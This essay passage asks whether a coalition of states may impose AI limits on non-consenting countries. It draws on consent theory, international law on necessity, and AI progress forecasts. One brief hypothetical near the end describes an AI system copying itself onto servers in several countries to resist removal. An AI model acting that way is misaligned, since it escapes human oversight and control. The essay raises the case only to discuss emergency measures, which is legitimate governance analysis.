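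Huemer argues that governments fail both conditions. They could ask their citizens, and some citizens are anarchists who would agree only if they abandoned their convictions. It also isn't enough that agreement would be reasonable. An employer may not force anyone to take a job, even one offered on terms that nobody could reasonably turn down.

A coalition imposing an AI rule would have the same difficulties. It can normally ask the other government for consent. If that government accepts a higher risk because it values economic growth or independence more, the coalition can reach a "yes" only by imagining that the government has different values. Someone might answer that these concerns are out of place when everyone could die. A commenter on the Practical Ethics post similarly objected that government needs no further justification because the alternative is intolerable chaos. The post's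 author replied that this defends government by its consequences, not by agreement. Likewise, according to the post, anyone who still thinks surgery is justified when the two conditions fail must be relying on something other than hypothetical agreement.

Stark argues that if suitably idealised people would choose a principle, their hypothetical consent can show that the principle is justified and give everyone a reason to follow it willingly. But such consent cannot show that anyone may enforce the principle against people who have not agreed. She illustrates the difference with Canada, whose government may be entirely legitimate even though an American citizen at home has no duty to obey Canadian law. Similarly, a limit on AI could be fair and well designed, and every state could have good reason to adopt it, without the coalition having any right to enforce it on non-member states.

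Stark also explains why philosophers turned to hypothetical consent. She quotes Thomas Nagel, who observes that nobody can make living under a political system voluntary, since people are born into one and most cannot leave. Nagel thinks the closest anyone can come to offering them a free choice is to show that everyone has sufficient reason to accept the system. Treaties are different because governments can join them or stay out. The coalition's best answer is that a limit on AI may work only if every state observes it, in which case the coalition cannot offer states a real choice either. That would explain why it had to fall back on hypothetical consent. But Stark notes that surgery performed against a patient's will is not voluntary, however good her reasons were for having it.

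### Can a refusal be void?

Anyone who wants to impose an AI rule can find a much stronger argument in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005), by the Brown University philosopher David Estlund, because it applies even to a state that has refused. Most people accept that consent can be void, for instance if someone gave it under threat. But on the traditional theory that all authority rests on consent, a refusal always prevents authority, however bad the motives behind it. Estlund asks why refusals should not have to meet standards too. He proposes that when someone has a moral duty to accept another person's authority and wrongly refuses, the refusal is sometimes void, and the person comes under that authority just as if they had agreed. He calls this *normative consent*.

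Estlund's example is a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and Joe refuses. On the traditional theory, he has escaped her authority because, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund thinks Joe is still under her authority. If she tells him to fetch bandages and he correctly believes it would be wiser to look for water first, he should normally fetch the bandages anyway. Estlund takes this to show that she has real authority, since Joe has a duty to obey her even when she makes some mistakes.

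Joe would be in the same position if she had never asked him to accept her authority, because a refusal would have been void and would not have freed him from it. Estlund also explains why only some important goals create such duties. Even if a temple to the true god would be immensely valuable, a stranger has no duty to obey orders to help build it. If a rescuer orders a bystander to help save a drowning swimmer, the bystander probably does have a duty to obey, because it would be wrong to refuse.

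Suppose that a coalition offers every state the same limit on advanced AI, with a fair share of the benefits of safe systems. The limit burdens each state only slightly, and without it everyone may die. One government believes all this but refuses to join because it hopes to profit while the others hold back. Its position is much like Joe's. If Estlund is right, its refusal could be void, and it would have the same duty to comply as the states that signed. The coalition would not need to show that the government was incapable, uninformed or irrational, or that the limit suited its values. Neither a loud objection nor the lack of an invitation would change this. The government could not excuse itself by showing that the coalition had set the limit slightly too low, just as Joe could not refuse to fetch the bandages.

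Estlund himself limits this argument. A void refusal puts the refuser under a duty to obey, but it "does not permit anyone to do anything" to them. If a friend who has often lent you his car asks to borrow yours for a trip to the cinema, you may be wrong to refuse, but he still may not take it. A person who wrongly refuses sex is still fully protected by the refusal. On this view, the unwilling government would have a duty to stop its AI project, but that would give nobody a right to destroy its data centre.

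Estlund (2017), in *Normative Consent and Authority*, suggests that the difference may arise because people have a stronger interest in being free from interference than in being free from moral duties. He admits that this needs a deeper explanation, and he leaves extreme cases open, such as a neighbour who spitefully bars you from his yard when people will die unless you can retrieve your dog from it. Many readers will think that you may go in. If so, the most likely explanation is that lives are at stake, which is the rival argument from harm to others.

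In *Against Normative Consent*, Frank (2016) argues against the idea of a duty to consent. Such a duty must come from some other moral reason, and Frank argues that this creates a dilemma. If that reason already requires everything the consent would require, the consent is superfluous. For example, people have a duty not to murder whether or not they consent to a ban on it. If the reason is more general, it leaves a choice about what to agree to. A man who has promised to lend his neighbour one tool a month must agree to lend something, but he may choose the rake over the hedge trimmer.

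Both sides of the dilemma are a problem for a coalition that relies on normative consent. If every state already has a duty not to build superintelligence, the coalition can appeal to that duty directly and does not need normative consent. If states have only a general duty to help prevent an AI catastrophe, the unwilling government may be able to meet it in another way, perhaps with strict domestic licensing or a treaty on different terms. The government would be wrong to do nothing, but it would not have to accept the coalition's particular rule.

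Frank thinks that Joe, too, already had a duty to do whatever best resolves the emergency. If that means obeying the flight attendant, he has to obey her anyway, and agreeing adds nothing. Estlund would answer that Joe should fetch the bandages even though they are not what the emergency most requires. An example in Maring's *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority* (2017) seems to counter this answer. A crowd must act together to survive, and only George "Foghorn" Wilson is loud enough for everyone to hear. His plan is one of several that would work. People should follow it, but only because they need to coordinate and nobody else can make himself heard. The need to coordinate could also explain why Joe should obey a slightly mistaken order. It could give states a reason to follow an imperfect AI treaty if no other treaty had any chance of wide support, although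 that reason would hold whether or not their refusal was void.

The comparison with Joe is also weakest for the governments that matter most here. Joe can see the injured passengers, so he has no excuse. A government that has studied the evidence and honestly concluded that the danger is small may be mistaken, but it is much harder to say that it does wrong by refusing. Estlund's argument is most persuasive against a state that acknowledges the danger and leaves others to deal with it.

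### If awake, if informed or if rational

"They would agree" can mean that people would agree if they were awake, if they were informed, or if they were rational. The three readings require very different amounts of guesswork about the person.

The hypothetical condition *if awake* changes the least about the patient. Estlund's 2017 chapter describes a saxophonist in a coma who would lose the fingers of his left hand if doctors operated, and his ability to sing if they let the disease spread. His doctors should use his actual beliefs and desires to work out which choice he was closest to making, rather than simply ask which loss is worse. Deciding this way involves his will, even though he cannot exercise it.

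The *if informed* version keeps the person's aims and corrects a belief, as with the man at the bridge. Enoch thinks this version can survive the transitivity argument, since the bystander cares only that the man would turn back, not why.

The appeal to what people would accept *if rational* is much weaker. Working out what a rational citizen would accept requires asking what there is good reason to accept, so the justification again comes from those reasons rather than from consent. Estlund makes a related point about Rawls, who assigns his imaginary choosers a standard set of aims instead of taking them from real people. Their choice is therefore not evidence of what any actual person wants.

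Unlike an unconscious patient, a working government can be asked for its consent, so the coalition would have to claim that the government would agree if informed. For that, the coalition must know something the government does not, such as alarming results from secret tests of a new AI system. The obvious response is to share the results and ask again. If there is really no time to do so, the case is like that of the bridge. If there is time but the coalition prefers to keep the results secret, it is more like a doctor who creates the conditions for the emergency exception himself.

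Once the government has seen the evidence and still refuses, the coalition can claim only that the government would agree if it were rational. The coalition's best option is then to use "rational" in a modest sense, meaning that one chooses effective means to one's own ends. Enoch allows that the transitivity argument may have less force against this sense. The coalition could say that the country's people want to survive and that the limit is the way to do it. But they also want medicine, prosperity and independence, and like Bostrom's heart patient they might accept some risk of death to get them. To conclude that they would agree, the coalition has to decide for them how likely the catastrophe is and how much risk is worth taking, so its claim that they would agree means little more than that it thinks they should.

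## Can a country be incapable of consenting?

An unconscious patient cannot answer a request for consent, but a state with a working government can. It has a foreign ministry and embassies, and it regularly answers requests from other states to fly through its airspace or arrest someone on its soil. A coalition that wants to limit AI there can send the same kind of request.

International law does not let the coalition guess whether a state would consent. The International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up articles in 2001 on when a state is responsible for breaking its obligations to another. The articles allow consent as an excuse, but the commission's commentary requires that it be "actually expressed by the State rather than merely presumed". The commission rejects the reasoning that a state would have consented if somebody had asked. Consent can be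 implied by what a state's officials actually do, as when arbitrators in 1911 held that France had implicitly consented to a British arrest because a French gendarme helped to make it.

The articles are not a treaty, and a defender of imposed AI rules could reply that the law is too strict, but would still have to find a state or a people that resembles the unconscious patient. The best candidates are states without a government, peoples whose government silences them, children and future generations, and states caught in a race.

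### States without a government

If a government has collapsed, there may be nobody to ask. Article 9 of the commission's articles deals with private people who step in at such times. Their conduct counts as an act of the state under three conditions:

- They are carrying out a government function, such as policing or border control.
- The official authorities are absent or are not performing that function.
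- The circumstances call for somebody to perform it.

The commission's main example comes from Tehran airport just after the Iranian revolution, where Revolutionary Guards took over immigration and customs checks. A tribunal later attributed their conduct to Iran on the grounds that, even if the new government had not authorised the Guards, it must have known what they were doing and had not specifically objected.

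The commission calls this "a form of agency of necessity", but article 9 offers only limited support to a coalition that wants to act on behalf of a collapsed state. The commission expects such cases only rarely, for example during revolution, armed conflict or foreign occupation. The article also determines only whose act something was, not whether it was lawful. Suppose a government falls and local engineers, with no ministry left to instruct them, shut down a data centre that is running a dangerous AI system. Article 9 might make the shutdown an act of their own state. It would not cover foreign pilots who bombed the building, because they would be acting for their own governments.

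Presumed consent is still most plausible when a country has no government. Outsiders who secured an abandoned data centre until a new government took office would be acting much like doctors who treat an unconscious stranger. The same limits would apply, so they would have to ask for the new government's consent as soon as it did.

Such cases will probably be rare, since advanced AI needs reliable electricity, imported chips and skilled staff, which a country without a government would struggle to provide. Civil war is a more likely problem, but it tends to leave a country with rival authorities rather than none. When Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960, part of the dispute was whether a regional authority could consent or only the central government.

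### Peoples whose government silences them

A dictatorship can answer a diplomatic note, but its answer may reveal little about what its people want. In *Revolution and Intervention*, Renzo (2020) argues that the right to self-determination belongs to the people, and that a state exercises it for them only while it is legitimate. If the state loses its legitimacy, outsiders may discount the dictator's refusal, but they still have to respect what the people want.

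Renzo writes about humanitarian intervention, in which outsiders use force to stop a regime from abusing its own population. He thinks the outsiders should get the people's actual consent if they can. If the regime makes this impossible, the outsiders should consider what the people agreed to in the past, and what the people would agree to now given the values they really hold. Otherwise a regime could protect itself from intervention by preventing its population from speaking.

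Parry (2025), in *Intervention and Consent*, applies the case of the unconscious transfusion patient to populations that cannot speak. It may be enough that they have not refused. Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, accepts a similar presumption for an unconscious victim of an attack, provided there is no evidence she would refuse rescue.

This reasoning is much weaker for AI. In a humanitarian intervention, the regime is the attacker, so it would be absurd to let it decide whether anyone may protect its victims. A government that censors the press is not attacking its people by permitting AI research, and it shares their interest in staying alive. If censorship alone allowed outsiders to presume consent, they could presume it for any policy they thought beneficial, from vaccination to tax reform.

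The coalition would also need a surrogate to speak for the silenced people. Parry considers several:

- **A representative sample of the population.** These people would bear the consequences, but they may be afraid to answer honestly, or may know only what the regime has told them.
- **The diaspora.** Emigrants can speak freely, but Parry notes that Cubans and Iranians in the United States often disagree politically with those who stayed, partly because such disagreement is a reason to leave. They also would not bear the costs.
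- **People elsewhere who have lived through something similar.** They could describe what an intervention is like. For an AI catastrophe there are no such people.

Parry also discusses a proposal by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who would let outsiders intervene briefly without consent, for instance by imposing a ceasefire, to find out what the population wants. Anything further would need the population's explicit approval. The equivalent for AI would be a short freeze followed by a consultation. But a freeze on AI would not help people speak freely, as a ceasefire does. The coalition would have to end the regime's censorship to hold an honest consultation, and that would be a far greater intrusion than the AI rule.

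It is also unclear whom to consult. Parry illustrates the problem with a proposed cap on footballers' pay. Fans of the richest clubs would vote against it, fans of all clubs together would vote for it, and the British public would vote against it. Another vote can't settle which group should decide. If the coalition consulted everyone whom an AI catastrophe might kill, it would have to consult the whole world, and everybody else could outvote the people whose consent it wanted to presume.

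### A court that presumed a people's consent

European judges have accepted in principle that outsiders may presume a people's consent. The case concerned European Union trade agreements with Morocco that also covered Western Sahara. In a dispute dating from the 1970s, Morocco claims the territory and the Front Polisario movement wants an independent state there for the Sahrawi people.

In *Western Sahara* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agreements were unlawful because the Sahrawi people had not consented. EU officials had consulted the territory's current inhabitants, but most of them are not Sahrawi, and much of the Sahrawi people lives in exile. The judges added that consent need not be explicit, and that the EU could presume it if an agreement imposed no obligation on the Sahrawi people and gave them a "specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable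 benefit" from their territory's resources. An objection from a movement claiming to represent them would not be enough to defeat this presumption. The agreements failed because they provided no such benefit.

A year later, the Council of the European Union cited these conditions in its *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the Union* (2025), which authorised a new agreement with Morocco. The EU promised to fund water and energy projects in the region and to send more aid to the refugee camps at Tindouf. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) records a legal action to annul the decision.

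*Benefit v Consent* (Pelliconi and Odermatt, 2024) objects that the judges substituted economic benefit for consent. *The Court of Justice of the European Union and the Western Sahara* (Cucca, 2025) argues that Morocco's will has replaced that of the Sahrawi people. The critics have a good point, because the test measures whether an agreement benefits the Sahrawi people, who could reasonably turn down a profitable agreement with a government whose claim to their land they reject.

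An imposed AI rule would fail even this generous test, because it exists to impose an obligation and nobody could verify its main benefit. The ruling also concerns a people without a recognised government of its own, so it gives little support to a coalition that wants to presume the consent of an ordinary state.

### Children and future generations

Small children and people not yet born cannot consent. Parry quotes the philosopher Cécile Fabre, who points out that the victims of humanitarian crises are often very young children. An AI catastrophe would kill children in every country, including countries whose governments had rejected the rule.

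A child's agreement is easier to presume than an adult's. A two-year-old has no religious commitments that a rescue could violate, and almost any life she might later choose requires her to survive. Strictly speaking, though, presuming her agreement is a judgement about her interests, as it was with F in the sterilisation case. The American Medical Association's *Decisions for Adult Patients Who Lack Capacity* (2022), part of its code of ethics, gives similar advice about adults who have never been able to decide. Those who choose for them should weigh the suffering a treatment causes, its likely benefit, any impairment it may leave and the patient's quality of life.

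Children also have surrogates. *Consent for Emergency Medical Services for Children and Adolescents* (2011), a policy statement on paediatric care, says that a parent or another authorised adult must normally consent. It also discusses exceptions, including when a parent's refusal puts the child at risk of significant harm. A coalition could compare itself to a court that orders a transfusion for the child of Jehovah's Witnesses, but the comparison would support the argument from harm to others rather than presumed consent, because the court is protecting the child from the parents' decision.

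It is hard even to say which future people's consent the coalition would be presuming. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies change who will be born, because they affect which couples meet and when they have children. After a few generations, a world that halted AI would contain different people from a world that raced to build it. Most people in either world might be glad to exist, and they would owe their existence to the policy their ancestors chose. If being glad to exist counts as consent to a halt, it also counts as consent to a race, provided that someone survives it.

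The philosopher Seana Shiffrin offers a more useful test in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from something worse. Shiffrin contrasts this with a rich man who breaks a stranger's arm by dropping gold from a plane onto people he cannot contact. The injured man may be better off overall, but the donor had no right to risk injuring him just to make him richer. On this view, future people's consent is easier to presume for a rule that spares them from permanent AI control than for a gamble on superintelligence that might make them rich. The test is less useful for extinction, because people who are never born do not need rescuing.

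Even if a coalition could presume the consent of every child and every future person, it would still lack the consent of living adults. Doctors may not take a woman's kidney on the grounds that her newborn baby would want them to. The International Law Commission applies the same principle to states. If an act requires the consent of several states, the consent of one does not excuse the act towards the others.

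Even if a country is more than its living adults, living adults still run the institutions that make its decisions, and the coalition can ask those institutions for consent. Renzo observes that political communities last for generations, which is why old treaties and constitutions bind people who never voted for them. This gives a government good reason to consider its country's future citizens when it answers.

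### States caught in a race

Some governments may want to stop building advanced AI but keep going because their rivals have not stopped. These governments can still consent, even if they don't seem free to choose, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to build superintelligence or stop. Each scores outcomes from 0 (a catastrophe) to 100 (surviving as the only state with superintelligence).

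- If both stop, each gets 60.
- If only one builds, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. If they survive, the builder gets 100 and the other gets 30.
- If both build, they neglect safety in their hurry, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. If they survive, each gets 70.

Multiplying each score by the chance of survival gives the expected results:

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
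| A stops | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets 24, B gets 80 |
| A builds | A gets 80, B gets 24 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building. It gets 80 instead of 60 if B stops, and 35 instead of 24 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and get 35, although each would get 60 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Both states would gain from a limit that bound them equally, but promises alone would not be enough, because either could get 20 more by cheating. Suppose that inspectors discover a secret project with probability *d*, and that the other state then starts building again, which leaves both with 35. The expected value of cheating is

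80(1 − *d*) + 35*d* = 80 − 45*d*,

which is less than 60 if *d* is above about 44 percent. The inspectors would have to be fairly good at finding secret projects, but they could miss some. If the danger from a single builder were above 40 percent instead of 20, even a successful cheat would expect less than 60. Each state would then be happy to stop, provided it was sure that the other had stopped too.

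Both states would agree to an enforced limit without any change in their beliefs or values. This means they can simply be asked, even though it may also make the case look ideal for presumed consent. A treaty can specify that it takes effect only when both have ratified it. Although the race makes it harmful for a state to stop alone, A loses nothing by ratifying alone, because it is still free to build. If B ratifies too, A's expected result rises from 35 to 60.

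Governments have used conditions like this before. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, could take effect only once it had at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted.

When a treaty needs particular states to ratify it, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named states to ratify it, and holdouts have kept it from taking effect for decades. A coalition might lose patience and impose an AI limit without the last few states, but it could not claim that they were unable to answer, because they would have received the offer and declined it.

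A holdout may also disagree about the danger. In the example, a state that put the risk from a race at 5 percent instead of 50 would expect 66.5 from racing, and would therefore reject a limit worth 60. It would do so at any risk below about 14 percent. (*Is denying the danger a refusal or a sign of incapacity?* considers whether such a low estimate could itself be evidence of incapacity.)

### When a surrogate can be reached

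If a patient cannot decide but someone authorised to decide for her is available, the doctor has to ask that person. Darlene Allen's hospital lost an early ruling partly because of this requirement. The AMA tells doctors to look first for a surrogate the patient appointed, and otherwise for a relative or someone else close to her. The surrogate is entitled to the same respect as the patient.

A people's ordinary surrogates are its government and parliament, and a coalition can usually reach both within a day. The coalition therefore has to ask them, however sure it is of the answer, just as a doctor has to ask an incapacitated patient's husband if he is in the waiting room.

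The coalition would also have to ask someone with the right authority. The International Law Commission notes that the official who can permit a search of an embassy may not be the one who can permit a foreign military base. A science minister who praises AI safety at a summit has not agreed to let foreign inspectors into the country's data centres.

Surrogates can abuse their position. A ruling family that owned the national AI company, for example, might refuse a limit to protect its own profits. Under AMA guidance, a doctor who believes that a surrogate's decision mainly serves the surrogate, or is clearly not what the patient would have wanted, should consult an ethics committee or similar body. Doctors may not take over the decision merely because they distrust the surrogate. A coalition that distrusted a government would likewise need an independent body to review its doubts.

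A government that can be reached today can say in advance what outsiders may do if it later becomes unreachable, much as a patient does in an advance directive. Renzo cites the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, in which Cyprus authorised Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom to intervene if the arrangements set up by the treaty broke down. A similar treaty on AI could name the states allowed to secure a country's data centres if its government collapsed, and the methods they could use.

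The Cypriot example is also a warning, because Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded the island in 1974, and its troops are still there. An AI treaty would therefore need precise limits and an end date. But if a coalition had years to propose such a treaty and never did, it could hardly claim after the government fell that asking for consent had been impossible.

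## Is there too little time to ask?

Suppose an unconscious woman has a tumour that surgeons should remove within a month, and she will probably wake tomorrow. Her illness is grave, but her doctors have time to ask whether she wants the operation. If she is also bleeding heavily, they have to stop the bleeding before they can ask. Doctors may treat a patient without asking only if the case is urgent, meaning that waiting for an answer would do her serious harm.

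Preparing a treatment also gives doctors time to ask. If surgeons need 40 minutes to get an operating theatre ready, somebody can spend that time trying to reach the patient's husband.

The LSU Law Center says the major abuse of the emergency exception is using it to treat chronically ill patients who cannot consent. A woman with advanced dementia may be seriously ill for years, which gives her doctors time to consult a guardian. If her heart suddenly stops, there is no time to ask, and the exception covers resuscitating her.

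The danger from AI could resemble the patient's dementia and last for decades, or it could resemble her cardiac arrest, with a particular system slipping out of control within days. A coalition that wants to impose an AI rule on an unwilling state has to show not only that a catastrophe would be terrible, but also that the harm could arrive, or become impossible to prevent, before that state had time to reply.

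### How fast AI is moving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. An AI model has a time horizon of four hours if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people four hours. The best models' time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At the current pace, the time horizon would grow tenfold in a year.

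The doubling time seems solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that amounts to only about four months of progress.

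It is less clear what the horizons mean outside the tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check. METR tried some that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

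*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on the chart would predict.

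Naam has much less data on Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew heavily on this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. A forecast that moves so far in three months could move back, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

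Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg also expect rapid progress. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) traces the forecast to an interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent.

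Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI, which could make them too optimistic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. Todd suggests that what company leaders expected within six months would have taken six to 18 months. If the same proportion held over longer periods, which is far from certain, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine.

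These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and AGI could arrive without causing a catastrophe. They still make it reasonable to prepare for serious danger within a few years, but they don't show that the danger will come before foreign governments can answer a request for consent.

### How long it takes to ask

Recent attempts to govern AI and weapons took, or may take, anything from a few months to well over a decade:

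- **A scientific panel: about five and a half months.** In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create a panel of 40 experts on AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It appointed them, over American objections, for terms starting on 12 February 2026, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records. The panel assesses evidence and cannot restrict anyone.
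- **A global framework: one year, if all goes well.** Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries in November 2026 to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. This is a target that governments may miss.
- **Rules on autonomous weapons: 13 years before drafting began.** Governments agreed in November 2026 to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have another two years to write them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

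At the doubling rate METR currently estimates, the time horizon of the best models would nearly triple in the five and a half months it took to set up the panel. Over 13 years, the same trend would give absurdly long time horizons, and nobody can predict what AI would look like by then.

The weapons talks lasted 13 years largely because governments disagreed about what the rules should be and whether to have binding ones at all. Most of them could have said what they thought of a particular proposal much sooner. In the same way, a patient who argues with her doctor for a month can still be asked what she wants, unlike an unconscious one. So the talks don't prove that asking takes too long, though supporters of imposed rules could cite them that way.

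A coalition also doesn't need every country to agree on a whole framework before it asks one government one question. For example, it could ask a government to delay a particular training run, the process in which a developer creates a new model, for 60 days. A government that already follows AI closely might answer within days or weeks. If it says no, the coalition has its answer, and its problem is then disagreement rather than lack of time. (*What follows when a government or its people have objected?* deals with such refusals.)

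Secrecy can make asking slower. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine confidential evidence but redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That is a sensible concern, but a foreign government that receives the redacted version cannot judge the alarm for itself and might reasonably take months to investigate. If the coalition's own companies hold the missing evidence, the coalition could shorten that time by arranging for that government's officials to see it in confidence.

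### What a delay would risk

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance that one happens during a consultation lasting *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*.

If *p* is 2 percent, a one-year consultation carries a 2 percent risk and a 13-year one carries about 23 percent. The 2 percent is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed yearly chance of catastrophe | Risk during one month | Risk during one year | Risk during 13 years |
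|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.2 percent | 2 percent | 23 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.9 percent | 10 percent | 75 percent |

At 10 percent, waiting a year looks reckless. At 0.1 percent, a year of talks would add very little danger, and the coalition would have a weak excuse for skipping them. A month of asking adds less than one percentage point in every row. (*Is denying the danger a refusal or a sign of incapacity?* considers how likely a catastrophe really is.)

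The table also overstates the risk added by asking first, because it counts all the risk during the consultation, including the part that the rule could not have prevented. If the rule would halve a yearly risk of 2 percent, a year's delay adds one percentage point of risk. If enforcing the rule on an unwilling state carried a 1 percent chance of starting an equally disastrous war, imposing it a year early would not reduce the total risk.

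Doctors must ask a patient who can answer, even though nearly every delay in treating a serious illness carries some small risk of death. A defender could reply that even a tiny risk is too much when everyone might die. With about eight billion people alive, a yearly risk of 2 percent means roughly 440,000 expected deaths for each day of delay. But on this reasoning the coalition should not wait even one day for a reply, however easy the other government is to reach, whereas doctors may not skip asking just because waiting carries some risk.

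The assumption that the risk stays constant is also doubtful. AI might be fairly safe this year and much more dangerous once it can do most research by itself. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent in the first year, 1 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. A one-year consultation starting now would carry a risk of 0.1 percent, while a three-year one would carry about 11 percent. Someone who believes the danger is growing quickly therefore has a strong reason to start asking now, while waiting for an answer adds little risk.

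### Grave and imminent peril

Article 25 of the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility sometimes excuses a state that breaks an international obligation out of necessity. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. The state cannot use this excuse if it helped create the situation, or if the obligation itself rules out a plea of necessity.

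Unlike the emergency exception in medicine, article 25 doesn't require the act to benefit the affected state. The article is useful here because it deals with how near a danger must be. The commission discusses several incidents in which governments claimed they could not wait.

In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship carrying men and supplies to rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 1967 the Liberian oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other attempts to stop the oil had failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no country protested.

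A Russian decree of 1893 is closer to a precaution against AI. Unrestricted hunting threatened to wipe out a population of fur seals on the high seas, and the hunting season was about to open. Russia banned sealing in the area, called the ban provisional, and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement with Britain. The seals had been in danger for some time, but the start of the season gave Russia a reason to act before it had an agreement. The start of a dangerous training run could give a coalition a similar deadline.

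The leading judgment on necessity concerns a much slower danger. Quimbee's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* recounts that Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty in 1977 to build dams and a canal on the Danube, and that construction began the following year. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part because it feared lasting environmental damage, including harm to Budapest's drinking water. It later argued that necessity excused the stoppage.

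In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the judges accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is established that its arrival, however far off, is no less "certain and inevitable". But they ruled against Hungary. The dangers were not sufficiently established in 1989, and Hungary could have protected Budapest's water in other ways, such as treating river water, though at greater cost. Negotiations that might have changed the project were also under way, and Hungary had helped to bring about the situation it complained of.

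A coalition that feared an AI catastrophe would have trouble meeting the same standard, because few people claim that a catastrophe is certain and inevitable. The commission allows for some scientific uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. The coalition could argue that it needs to prove only a real danger, just as an engineer can establish that a bridge is unsafe without proving that it will fall. That seems a fair reading, but the coalition would not be the sole judge of its evidence. The commission also says that a peril "merely apprehended as possible" is not enough. The Illinois judges in Darlene Allen's case were more lenient, since they treated a possible overdose as an emergency.

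The requirement that the act be the only way is even harder to meet. The commission counts cooperation with other states as an alternative, and a lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it is more costly or less convenient. So if the coalition could put its proposal to the other government and get a reply in time, it could not claim that imposing the rule was the only way.

The states most able to impose a rule may also have helped create the danger. The United States has several of the leading AI companies. If it had encouraged them to race ahead and then pleaded necessity against a smaller state that was trying to catch up, the smaller state could answer, as Slovakia did to Hungary, that the state making the plea had contributed to the danger. A minor contribution does not defeat the plea, but years of supporting the race would be hard to call minor.

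Article 25 would also be of little help to a coalition that wanted to bomb a data centre. Other rules of international law govern the use of force, and the commission says article 25 does not settle whether states may use force for humanitarian ends without United Nations authorisation.

### Which measures could not wait

The best candidate for an emergency that leaves too little time to ask is an incident already in progress. Suppose an AI system has started copying itself onto servers in several countries and becomes harder to remove every hour. The government of one of those countries does not answer its emergency line. Outsiders who briefly cut the affected servers there off from the internet would be acting much like doctors who resuscitate a patient. The outsiders would have to keep calling and hand control back once somebody answered.

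A short freeze on a particular training run might also qualify if the coalition discovered the danger the night before the run was due to start. If it knew three weeks ahead, it would have time to ask the developer. If the coalition doesn't ask because it worries that the developer would hurry or hide the project, it already expects a refusal, and the medical exception does not apply when doctors have reason to believe the patient would refuse.

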